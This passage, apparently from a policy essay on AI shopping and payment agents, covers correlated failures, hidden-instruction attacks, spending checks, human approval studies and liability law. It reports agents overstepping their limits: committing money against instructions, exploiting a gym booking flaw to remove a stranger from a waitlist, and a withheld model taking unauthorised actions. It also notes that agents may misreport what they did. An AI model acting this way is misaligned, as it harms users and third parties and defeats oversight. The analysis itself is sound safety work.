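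The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of the same model probably fail together. A hidden instruction that fools one user's agent may well fool the next user's too.

Suppose 10,000 users' agents each place one $150 order, and each order has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about five orders fail, and more than 20 failures would be extremely unlikely. If the agents are copies that all fail together, usually no orders fail, but 1 time in 2,000 all 10,000 do. The average is five failed orders either way, and each user faces the same risk, but in the second case a bank or agent provider that has to cover the losses could owe up to $1.5 million at once.

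An attacker makes this worse because he can deliberately create the occasions when the agent fails. Once he finds an instruction that works, he can put it on as many pages as he likes.

It helps a register in some ways that copies of an agent share the same failures. Testing one copy provides evidence about all of them, and one confirmed report is a reason to suspend every copy. But any weakness the test misses is also present in every copy. Registering many agents doesn't necessarily spread the risk either, because several providers may build on the same model. A useful register would record which model each agent runs on.

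A spending limit written in ordinary code doesn't share the model's weaknesses, so it can still block purchases above the limit when every copy of the model has gone wrong.

### What the incidents establish

Experiments leave out much of what happens when people use agents for real errands. There are few public incidents, and the evidence for some of them is weak.

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small startup in San Francisco, asked an AI bot to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to a New York Times story that The Star (2026) reprinted, the bot looked for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated while he slept. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, against his original instructions. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news programme, later repeated the story but cited the same newspaper, so its report is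 not independent confirmation.

These accounts describe a commitment rather than a payment, and they don't mention an attacker. If there was none, the agent broke its user's instructions by itself, which suggests the danger lay in the agent. But it had also sent harmless messages that night, and the costly action was another message. A check on card payments would not have caught it. Catching it would have required checking any message that promised money.

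In August 2026, an Australian man's agent misused his gym's booking software after he asked it to book popular morning classes. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, which relays an ABC News report, says the agent found a flaw and used it to book further ahead than the gym allowed. The man then asked whether it could move him to the top of a waiting list. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved the man from fourth to third. It said it had been testing whether the software checked who was cancelling a booking. He told it to undo the removal, but it couldn't.

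Part of this story seems to come from what the agent told its user, and agents don't always describe their actions accurately. If the story is correct, both the agent and the gym were at fault. A more careful agent would have reported the flaw without using it on a stranger. But the gym's software should have refused to let one customer cancel another's place, whether a person or an agent made the request. Registering the agent would not have fixed the flaw, though it might have helped the gym find someone to complain to.

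The evidence is weakest for Axios's October report that some agents had apparently acted independently of bank customers' instructions. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* says Axios cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

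According to International Business Times, Reuters had its own sources for saying that large banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions. In many of the cases Axios described, customers had given the agents their logins and permission to use their accounts. The access was unauthorised in the sense that the banks hadn't approved it, which is much less alarming than software breaking into accounts.

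To establish that an agent had exceeded its instructions, an investigator would need the customer's request, which a bank normally doesn't have, and the agent's records. None of these reports describes such an investigation. The claims could well be true, but for now they are allegations from unnamed people, and they don't show whether a few badly designed agents were responsible or ordinary agents occasionally went wrong.

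### A model that OpenAI did not release

Sometimes a developer decides that a whole agent is too dangerous to use. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

OpenAI presumably reached this verdict by watching many actions, and "not reliably" suggests that the model sometimes stayed within its scope. The case therefore shows that a developer can find an agent's overall pattern of behavior bad enough to hold it back, even if many of its actions would have been harmless.

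OpenAI couldn't release the model and rely on action checks to block bad actions, because a check protects people only if the agent can't get around it. An agent that picks products from the top row will still stop when a payment company enforces a $150 limit. But an agent that looks for ways past its restrictions, as the one at the gym reportedly did, might try to get past the check too. It could also cause harm through an action that nobody had thought to check.

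Checking every action works well for an agent that makes mistakes, but much less well for one that doesn't respect limits. An agent of the second kind has to be caught earlier, by someone who can test it at length. Before release, that is usually the developer, because a shop doesn't have access to the model yet.

A register could ask providers for the results of such tests, or have an independent tester repeat them, and treat the results differently from those of shopping-skill tests. It could still admit an agent that sometimes misses a slightly better pair of shoes, with a low spending limit, but it should not admit one that often steps outside its permissions until the provider has fixed the problem.

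## What wrong refusals cost, and which actions deserve a check

An action check that stops a user's agent from buying worthless shoes can also stop it from buying the pair she wanted. Whether every action deserves a check depends on how often bad purchases and wrong refusals happen and how much harm each does.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, agents make 1,000,000 purchases, and 1,000 of them are unsafe. A check catches 95% of the unsafe purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Most people would call this check accurate.

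| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe purchases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good purchases | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All purchases | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

When good purchases outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, a check that refuses 95% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the good ones is right in under 9% of its refusals. It refuses more than ten good purchases for every unsafe one it stops.

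The check may still be worth running if each unsafe purchase would cause a $5,000 loss. It would then save $4.75 million, and a company might accept 9,990 annoyed customers in return. If each loss were $20, the check would save only $19,000.

A formula gives the loss at which the check starts to pay for itself. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the share of purchases that are unsafe.
- *s* is the share of unsafe purchases that the check catches.
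- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of good purchases that it flags.
- *c* is the cost of one wrong refusal.
- *k* is the cost of running the check once.

If an unsafe purchase loses *L* dollars, the check saves *p* × *s* × *L* per purchase on average. It costs (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c* in wrong refusals, plus *k*. The two sides are equal when

*L* = ((1 − *p*) × *f* × *c* + *k*) / (*p* × *s*)

If a wrong refusal costs $10 and the check costs a cent to run, this gives

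(0.999 × 0.01 × $10 + $0.01) / (0.001 × 0.95) ≈ $116

For the million purchases, wrong refusals cost $99,900 and running the check costs $10,000, a total of about $116 for each of the 950 unsafe purchases it stops. So the check is worth running on a $150 pair of shoes if the user would lose the whole $150, but not if returning them would cost her only $15.

The break-even amount depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the check wrongly flagged 0.1% of good purchases, it would break even at $21. With no false alarms, it would break even at about $11, which comes entirely from the cost of running the check. A spending limit in ordinary code comes close to having no false alarms, because it flags only orders over the limit. So it makes sense to enforce such limits on nearly every payment, even where a more error-prone judgement about fraud would do more harm than good.

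The share of unsafe purchases matters just as much, and it depends on what "unsafe" means. If only 1 purchase in 10,000 is unsafe, the break-even loss rises to nearly $1,160. If "unsafe" includes buying the wrong item, which happened in over a fifth of the runs in Visa's test, the break-even loss falls to about 50 cents. But a check that catches 95% of wrong items would be hard to build, because that requires knowing what the user wanted.

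The formula also treats the unsafe share as fixed, but thieves respond to checks. If a shop stopped checking purchases under $116, it would soon see many fraudulent orders just under that amount. Checking a random sample of small purchases would discourage this while flagging fewer honest customers than checking every one.

### What happens after a wrong refusal

The $10 in the example is a guess, and the real cost varies widely. A shopper whose bank wrongly declines her card can often use another one a minute later. If she gives up, the shop loses the profit on the sale. An agent may have only one card, and if that card is declined while its user is asleep, the last seat on a cheap flight may sell before the user can step in.

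A company can make its wrong refusals cheaper by offering another way forward. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the company's coding agent that works in two stages. The first is deliberately suspicious, and the second reconsiders whatever the first has flagged:

| | Good actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Break-even if a wrong block costs $10 | Break-even if it costs 5 cents |
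| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | $920 | $15 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | $60 | $12 |

The last two columns put Anthropic's error rates into the formula and keep the other figures from the shopping example. At $10 per wrong block, the suspicious version is a poor choice, even though it catches more dangerous actions. At 5 cents, the two are nearly equal. The lower figure fits the coding agent better, because after a wrong block the agent sees the reason for it and usually needs only one retry to find another way to do the job.

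These error rates come from a different kind of work, and the miss rates in the table are based on only 52 real dangerous actions. But the same idea would work in a shop. A shop that tells the agent "this order needs your user's approval" loses less from a false alarm than one that ends the session without explanation.

### Agents blocked by accident

Many agents currently get no explanation when they are blocked, because the systems that block them were built to stop malicious bots. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, explains in Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) that websites have many defences against bots that try to scam or hack them. Agents set off the same defences. Users have also reported on Reddit that Google blocked some accounts that use Muse, citing "suspicious activity".

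Walmart's checks interrupted Muse although the two companies are partners. Engadget reports that defences against scraping on the property site Zillow also sometimes catch agents that the site otherwise permits. Google's human-verification test can mistake people's traffic for a bot's when they browse through a VPN, which routes many users through shared addresses. Canal expects the defences against agents to make browsing more irritating for humans too.

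A refusal can also send a user somewhere less safe. One eBay customer used Muse to compile a daily list of watches for sale until the agent could no longer open the listings. The Paypers reports that when The Verge tried similar searches, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. eBay says it permits some agent-assisted browsing and blocks unauthorised scraping, but it did not explain why Muse had lost access. Scams are much easier to run through copied listings than on eBay itself, so this refusal may have increased the danger to the buyer.

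Most shops can't tell how often this happens to them. Under a quarter of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic, and PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that none of the merchants it studied could fully connect AI visits to completed purchases. A shop might know that its bot filter stops 1% of human customers but not that it stops 30% of the agents that customers send, so it would see the fraud the filter prevented without seeing the sales it lost.

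### From opening a page to wiring money

False alarms accumulate when a company checks every step. Suppose buying a pair of shoes takes 25 actions, and each check wrongly flags 1% of good actions. If the false alarms are independent, about 22% of good shopping trips will trigger at least one, compared with 1% if the company checks only the order.

The consequences of an action are therefore a better guide to where checks belong than the number of actions an agent takes:

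| Action | What a mistake can cost | Can the user undo it? | A sensible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsing | Usually very little | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks | No approval for each page |
| Filling a cart | Little for the user, but other shoppers may miss out | Yes | A limit on repeated holds |
| Paying by card | The price, or the cost of a return | Often | A spending limit on every payment, and a person's approval above a set amount |
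| Adding a payee | Nothing until money moves | Yes, until then | A person's approval |
| Irreversible transfer | The whole amount | No | A hard limit and a person's approval |

Running cost alone rules out an action check on every page view. If 1 page view in 100,000 led to a loss, a one-cent check with no false alarms would break even only if that loss were about $1,050. Anthropic's coding agent similarly skips the action check when it only reads files. But a web page can contain a hidden instruction, so scanning what the agent reads is sensible, as long as it doesn't interrupt the user.

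Filling a cart has almost no downside for the user, but repeated holds can keep goods from other shoppers. This happened at The RealReal, which changed its bot system after The Verge's report. Asking every customer to approve every addition to a cart would be a clumsy way to prevent this.

Card payments fall near the break-even point in the example, so the right check depends on the purchase. A $40 shirt that the user can return hardly needs more than a spending limit, but a $600 non-refundable ticket probably warrants asking the user first.

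When a bank decides whether to check a new payee, it should count the potential losses from later transfers to that payee. If it counted only the immediate loss, it would never check, because adding a payee loses no money by itself. People rarely add payees, so confirming each one takes them little time, and an unfamiliar recipient is more suspicious than the electricity company they pay every month. If 1 new payee in 100 were fraudulent, the check in the example would break even at about $11.

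An irreversible transfer most deserves a check, because the user may lose everything she sends. But if a wrong refusal costs $200, perhaps because a late deposit loses her a flat, the break-even loss rises to about $2,100. A bank can reduce that cost by holding the transfer and asking her at once, instead of refusing it and leaving her to find out the next day.

Agents seem particularly weak at judging for themselves which payments deserve a pause. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on simulated online fraud. After expressing concern, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), but in only 3 of 360 episodes that involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet. Those that went ahead mostly cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. One agent said it would confirm the payment of a non-refundable fee to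 somebody's personal account.

These are the agents' own explanations, which may not be the real causes. The pattern still suggests that an agent's software should hold any payment the agent expresses concern about until the user has checked it. The chance that such a payment is unsafe is presumably much higher than 1 in 1,000.

### Harms without a price

The formula needs a loss in dollars, which some mistakes don't have. The simulated day of errands in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) includes one action that would read the user's private messages and another that would announce publicly that she is travelling. The dollar loss from either is hard to estimate. The announcement might do nothing, or a burglar might learn from it that her home is empty.

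Read-only access can also carry risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners about permissions for AI agents. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. A bank that gives agents read-only access should therefore ask the customer which accounts the agents may read, even though the agents can't move money.

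Money is also a poor measure when someone other than the customer bears the harm. The Australian whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list lost nothing, so a company that counted only its own customers' losses would see no need to check the action. For such actions, a fixed prohibition makes more sense than a calculation, because no amount of convenience to one customer justifies letting her agent cancel another customer's booking.

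### Do people read what they approve?

A person's approval only helps if they look at what they are approving. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous.

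Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Asking a person as well would have caught only six more than the 937 the check blocked.

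Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had none of their own files at stake. A user who sees $900 about to leave her account would probably read more carefully. But real programmers describe similar habits. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how carefully they read, so the true figures are probably worse.

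Yan studied tasks closer to shopping, with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. About a third approved $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

Some of them may have liked the lounge pass, and a user who agrees to an extra purchase hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Even so, this is weak protection against an agent that overspends. Participants also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. With those two rates in the formula and everything else unchanged, the break-even loss rises from $116 to about $1,000. This figure is very rough, because participants knew that nothing was real and unrequested actions were far more common than they should be in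 real life.

Asking less often doesn't guarantee that people will read more carefully. Another group in the study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending or deleting. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions. The comparison is not exact because the groups saw somewhat different sets of requests.

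The content of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what approval would do. Most people learn little from a line of code, and not much more from "Allow purchase?" The user needs to see the amount, the recipient, and whether she can get the money back.

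But a clearer display may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### What shoppers say they want to approve

Shoppers mostly say they want final approval, but the numbers depend heavily on the question. Only 6% of consumers in PYMNTS's research would let an agent make a purchase on its own, while 69% of Americans in a survey reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026) would let AI buy something without asking them about that transaction. These results are less contradictory than they look, because "something" could be a minor purchase such as dish soap.

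People seem especially unwilling to give up the choice of product. Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% of US consumers would let AI make purchase decisions, even for household supplies. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports that 53% would require their approval before any purchase goes through. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three quarters were uncomfortable with an agent that buys and pays by itself, even if they could set spending limits in advance.

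People who want to approve an agent's purchases may not be able to judge them. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 43% of American adults lack confidence in judging whether an agent's request is legitimate. SEON sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in this result, but it is consistent with the results of the experiments.

### Should a person confirm every payment?

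The case for asking the user to approve each payment is better than the coding studies suggest. A programmer may face hundreds of requests in a day, while someone whose agent shops for her might pay for three things a week, so she is less likely to tire of being asked. She also has information that no program has, such as that she bought a pair of shoes on the way home.

People can supervise agents well in some conditions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested designs that push shoppers into bad choices, for example through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often avoided them by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which would also end some good purchases. They also missed some of the agent's actions because they had to watch its written plan and its browser at the same time.

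Constant watching also removes most of the reason to have an agent. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that approving something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". A user who wants an agent to buy shoes when their price drops below $100 may be in a meeting when the approval request arrives. If agents take over groceries, subscriptions and household bills, three approvals a week could become thirty, and users will start to treat the requests like cookie notices, which people dismiss without reading.

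Asking the user about the whole errand once, as AP2 does with its open mandates, and again only if the agent is about to exceed its limits would make more sense. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. They may also have more reason to reject a plan, since many individual requests are routine.

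For returnable goods, a notice after the purchase could replace approval before it. In a survey by the advertising company RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let an agent buy within a $250 budget if they could return the item within seven days. About a third would without that option. A user who gets the message "Bought for $138, cancel by Friday" has several days to notice a mistake, while she might look at an approval pop-up for only a few seconds.

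That doesn't work for a wire transfer, because she can't cancel it on Friday. A bank should ask her before it sends the money, and ask rarely enough that the question looks unusual. It could also make her type in the amount or the recipient's name, which is harder to do without reading than pressing "Approve".

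## Who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong

Suppose the user's agent ignores her $150 limit and pays $180 for final-sale running shoes that she can't return. It seems fair that whoever bears the loss should also decide whether agents may make such purchases. Rick Wurster of Schwab appealed to this idea when he asked who is liable for an outside agent's mistakes. Bank of America in effect did the same when it said its restriction would last while it worked out who is liable.

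Making a company pay for mistakes is attractive because it gives the company a reason to prevent them. A bank that had to refund $180 whenever an agent overspent would soon learn which agents overspend. But this would work only if the bank could recognise those agents and couldn't pass the cost on to someone else.

The party that decides whether to allow an agent's transaction would also need to gain something when the transaction goes well. Suppose a user wants her agent to move $400 from an account that pays 0.1% to one that pays 4%, which would earn her $15.60 more a year. If 1 transfer in 2,000 goes wrong and loses the whole $400, the expected loss is 20 cents, a risk she would gladly take. If her bank had to refund failed transfers, it would bear that risk and get none of the interest, so it would probably refuse the transfer.

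"Loss" also has to mean a loss from something going wrong. The bank loses a low-interest deposit when the transfer succeeds. If that counted as a loss, any company could refuse an agent for taking business elsewhere, and the principle would have little to do with safety.

### When the agent spends $180

Who pays for the shoes depends on how the user paid and where she lives:

| Payment | Main rule | Is the $180 payment authorised? | Who usually pays |
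| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US debit card or bank account | Regulation E | Yes, if she gave the agent her card details or login | The user |
| US credit card | Regulation Z | Probably | The user, or the shop if she wins a dispute over the goods |
| US business payment or wire | Article 4A | It binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure | The customer |
| Consumer payment in the EU | PSD2 | It depends on whether she consented to this payment | The user if she did, and otherwise usually her bank |

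Regulation E limits what an American consumer can lose to an unauthorised electronic payment from her bank account, often to $50 if she reports it quickly. A payment is unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. But the regulation excludes payments by anyone to whom she gave her card or login, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this exclusion even to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what she allowed.

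Mondaq's legal alert interprets the rule the same way for AI agents, so the user would pay the $180. It makes little difference whether the agent legally counts as a tool. If it does, as the Ninth Circuit held under the hacking statute, the user started the payment herself. If the agent provider started it, she would still pay because she had given the provider her card.

This rule looks harsh in cases of prompt injection. If a thief tricks a user into revealing her password and then empties her account, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau considers the transfer unauthorised, and the bank bears most of the loss. If the thief instead hides an instruction on a web page and her agent follows it and sends him the money, he never has her password, and the transfer comes from software she allowed to access her account. Read literally, the rule would make her pay for the second fraud but not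 the first, although she was no more careless. A court might well read it more generously.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But it counts a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means that the consumer's own conduct made it look as if she had given permission, and giving an agent her card number arguably does that. According to Mondaq, this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

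A credit card user can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. This doesn't fit the shoes very well, because the shop delivered the pair the agent ordered at the price the agent accepted. Her complaint is really about the agent. Mondaq expects some customers to present this sort of regret as a delivery problem anyway, and in practice the shop bears the loss when they succeed. A shop that loses too many disputes may also face penalties, or its payment processor may drop it.

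Shops therefore fit the principle poorly. They pay for some agents' mistakes, but most can't tell which customers are agents. Mondaq notes that a large merchant can use a contract to pass this risk to the company that runs the agent, but a small one is less likely to have the bargaining power.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers business payments and wires. Suppose a small company's agent sends a supplier $50,000 instead of $5,000. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code for each payment, and the bank followed it in good faith, the order generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. The company can avoid liability if it proves that the order didn't come from anyone it had trusted with its payments or anyone who got in through its own systems, but it could hardly prove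 that about its own agent.

The company can protect itself beforehand, though, by restricting in writing which orders the bank may accept. Article 4A generally requires the bank to follow such an instruction. If the company had told the bank to require a second employee's approval for any order above $10,000, and the bank sent the $50,000 without it, the bank would probably bear the loss.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) agrees that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, a reading that benefits the banks the association represents. The paper adds that the card networks voluntarily go further than federal law and charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised transactions. That promise probably doesn't cover the shoes, since the payment counts as authorised. The association also worries that agents looking for lower fees will pay through newer systems,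 such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), which may offer fewer protections than cards.

None of these rules settles what the agent provider owes the user. Mondaq concludes that general legal principles apply case by case, and that the result depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A signed mandate with a $150 limit would help her a great deal. Without one, she might have to sue a large company for $30.

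This is a strange result, because the provider is usually best placed to stop an agent from overspending. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This reverses the principle that whoever pays should decide, because a legislature would first ask who can best prevent the mistake and then make them pay. In the shoe example, that would be the provider, which could have put the $150 limit in ordinary code.

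### Why a European bank pays first

Under European law, the first question is whether the customer consented to the payment in the way she and her bank had agreed. If she approved €180 on her phone, she consented, even if the agent had ignored her limit. If the agent used her password and nobody asked her to approve the payment, she has a better case that it was unauthorised. The bank has to show that she authorised it, and a record of a correct login isn't always enough.

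Under PSD2, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent is gross negligence. But if the bank didn't require multi-factor authentication, she generally pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently. Britain has kept similar rules, with a £35 limit.

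The bank has to refund the customer first, even if a licensed payment company started the payment. The bank can then recover the money from that company if the company was at fault, which is one reason the company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

European banks are more exposed to losses than American banks but have less power to refuse outside companies, which is the opposite of what the principle would predict. An American bank can refuse an agent's transfer for almost any reason and charge the customer if one gets through, while a European bank has to justify refusing a licensed company and may have to cover the loss first. Europe can make banks pay for transfers they can't freely refuse because the banks can recover the money from someone else. This arrangement may not work as well with AI agents, which few European banks have dealt with under these rules.

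Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse many customers deceived into authorising a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost. The scheme wouldn't cover an agent that simply overspent. It is less clear whether it would apply if a thief deceived the agent rather than the customer.

### How contracts move the loss

American banks have been rewriting their agreements to make customers responsible for agents' mistakes. Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from 24 November it may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. According to National Law Review, the new terms also treat every payment an agent starts as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor agents.

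The bank already had a similar rule for people. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that applied from May, a customer who let an accountant use her account was responsible for all the accountant's transactions, including ones she "did not want or intend". But an accountant gets a separate username and password, and the customer can restrict some helpers to viewing the account. An AI agent that signs in with her password has no such restriction, so she has much the same liability but less control. Wells Fargo could fix this by letting her appoint an AI agent the way she appoints a person.

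The 18 March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already made the customer responsible if her agent misread her instructions or exceeded the authority she gave it. The bank would treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own, with no obligation to investigate whether they were valid. The customer was supposed to monitor the agent, and the bank might ask her to prove that she had withdrawn her consent in time.

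The next version takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to National Law Review, but on 27 October 2026 according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. It also prohibits outside AI tools from using customers' login details, More reports. JPMorgan had made customers liable for their agents at least six months before Dimon told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents in.

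Citi, Citizens and PNC have followed, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi's change applies only to outside agents, so customers who use the bank's own AI tools take on no extra liability. That is fair if Citi controls how its tools behave, but it also gives customers a reason to prefer them to outside agents. Target also now classifies purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

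Chase's terms may change less than they appear to, because a consumer can't sign away her rights under the law behind Regulation E, and the regulation already makes her responsible if she gives an agent her login. Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) describes the terms as the bank's contractual position, not a court's finding about who is liable in every dispute.

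Citi's terms seem to go furthest when a login leaks. According to More, if a customer gives her password to an AI service and the password later leaks, Citi can treat any use of it as authorised. But Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave access, and she never gave it to the thief who hacked the service, so Citi would probably struggle to enforce this term against a consumer.

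She can also end her responsibility for future payments by telling the bank that the agent is no longer authorised. The bank then bears the risk, so it needs to be able to stop that agent. National Law Review suggests that banks be ready to reset the customer's login and train staff to record the agent's name and provider. The principle works well here because the bank starts to bear the loss just as it learns which agent to refuse.

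### Can a bank refuse an agent at the customer's risk?

A bank that makes customers liable for their agents' mistakes can't rely as heavily on the cost of those mistakes as a reason to block agents. JPMorgan's customer already pays if her agent sends $500 instead of $400. If JPMorgan also forbids the transfer, she is liable without having the choice that would justify her liability. Wells Fargo's position is more consistent because it lets customers use agents and holds them responsible, although it too reserves the right to block agents.

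JPMorgan could reply that its terms are a backstop. According to Exame, its chief financial officer said the bank blocks services that share credentials when it can. Some will get past it, and the bank needs a rule for those cases. Similarly, a swimming pool can ban diving and refuse to pay for injuries to people who dive anyway. This is a fair reply, but it means the bank has to defend the ban on other grounds.

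A bank's best remaining reason to refuse agents is that thieves are harder to spot when users share their passwords with agents. Federal law still makes the bank pay for most of what thieves take, and no contract with the user changes that. But this doesn't justify refusing an agent that has its own identity and a spending limit.

Disputes also cost the bank money even when it wins them. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many customers to seek help and compensation from their banks when an agent makes a mistake. If each complaint takes an employee an hour, a bank with 100,000 complaints a year pays for 100,000 hours of work. It could offset that expense by charging for agent access, or reduce it by accepting only agents whose providers handle complaints.

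A bank might also refuse an agent's transaction to protect its customers from losses they can't afford. Banks already delay some suspicious transfers for this reason. But JPMorgan's March agreement disclaims any automatic review of whether an agent's actions are practical or appropriate, which fits badly with that aim. The same agreement subjects all scheduled transfers to internal review, including for fraud, so the bank does protect customers to some extent.

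JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require an agent to label its traffic and to answer truthfully when asked whether it is human, but the bank can still block an agent that does both, at its "sole discretion". If the customer bears the loss from the agent's mistakes, the bank should at least tell her what other risk led it to block the agent.

American Express, by contrast, is currently the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger. The investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze (2026), says American Express is also an authorised connection in Muse, where users can limit or revoke the agent's access.

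American Express accepts some of the loss and lets the agent transact, while JPMorgan leaves the loss with the customer and refuses the agent. American Express may expect to earn more from extra purchases than it pays in claims, and a mistaken card purchase is usually smaller and easier to reverse than a transfer. One company's choice is thin evidence, but it suggests that accepting liability doesn't have to make a company more restrictive, provided it also profits when purchases go well.

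Someone whose card has no such protection can cap her own loss. Kiplinger passes on a suggestion to give the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. If the account holds $200, the agent can't spend more than that, assuming she has switched off overdrafts and automatic top-ups.

### An underwriter's refusal as a safety judgement

An insurer could satisfy the principle better than a bank can, because it earns a premium when it covers a safe agent and pays a claim when it covers an unsafe one. It therefore has a reason both to admit agents and to refuse them.

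*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal for how to lock up funds, file claims and pay reimbursements when an agent fails. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies published it in April 2026. They argue that better models can make failures rarer but can't guarantee that a particular user gets her money back.

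For a task such as writing a report, a neutral party holds the user's payment in escrow until someone verifies that the agent has done the work. If the report never arrives, the user gets her payment back, which is enough because she had little else to lose.

Holding the agent's fee in escrow protects a user much less when the agent also handles her money. Suppose she pays a $2 fee for an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and it loses the money on a risky trade. Returning the $2 would cover almost none of her loss. For tasks like this, the standard can require the agent provider to post collateral before the agent touches her funds. It also allows for an underwriter, which assesses the risk, charges a premium and promises to reimburse her.

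An underwriter would judge an agent's safety by setting a price to cover it. Suppose one agent loses the full $10,000 in 1 conversion out of 2,000, and another in 1 out of 50. The expected losses are $5 and $200 per conversion. An underwriter that adds 50% for costs and profit would charge $7.50 to cover the first agent and $300 to cover the second. If using an agent saves the user $60 on the exchange rate, she will pay to cover the first agent but won't use the second. The underwriter could also refuse to cover the second at any price.

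An underwriter could examine an agent once at registration to set a general price for covering it, then decide before each large transfer whether to cover that transfer. The underwriter could also attach conditions, such as a $1,000 limit until the agent has a longer record. A provider that thought the decision was wrong could ask another underwriter, which is easier than appealing to the only register or to JPMorgan.

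An underwriter's refusal wouldn't always mean the agent was dangerous. The underwriter might turn away a student's careful open-source agent because there was too little data to set a price. It might also refuse a very good agent that too many people use, since copies of one model can fail at the same time and produce more claims than the underwriter could pay.

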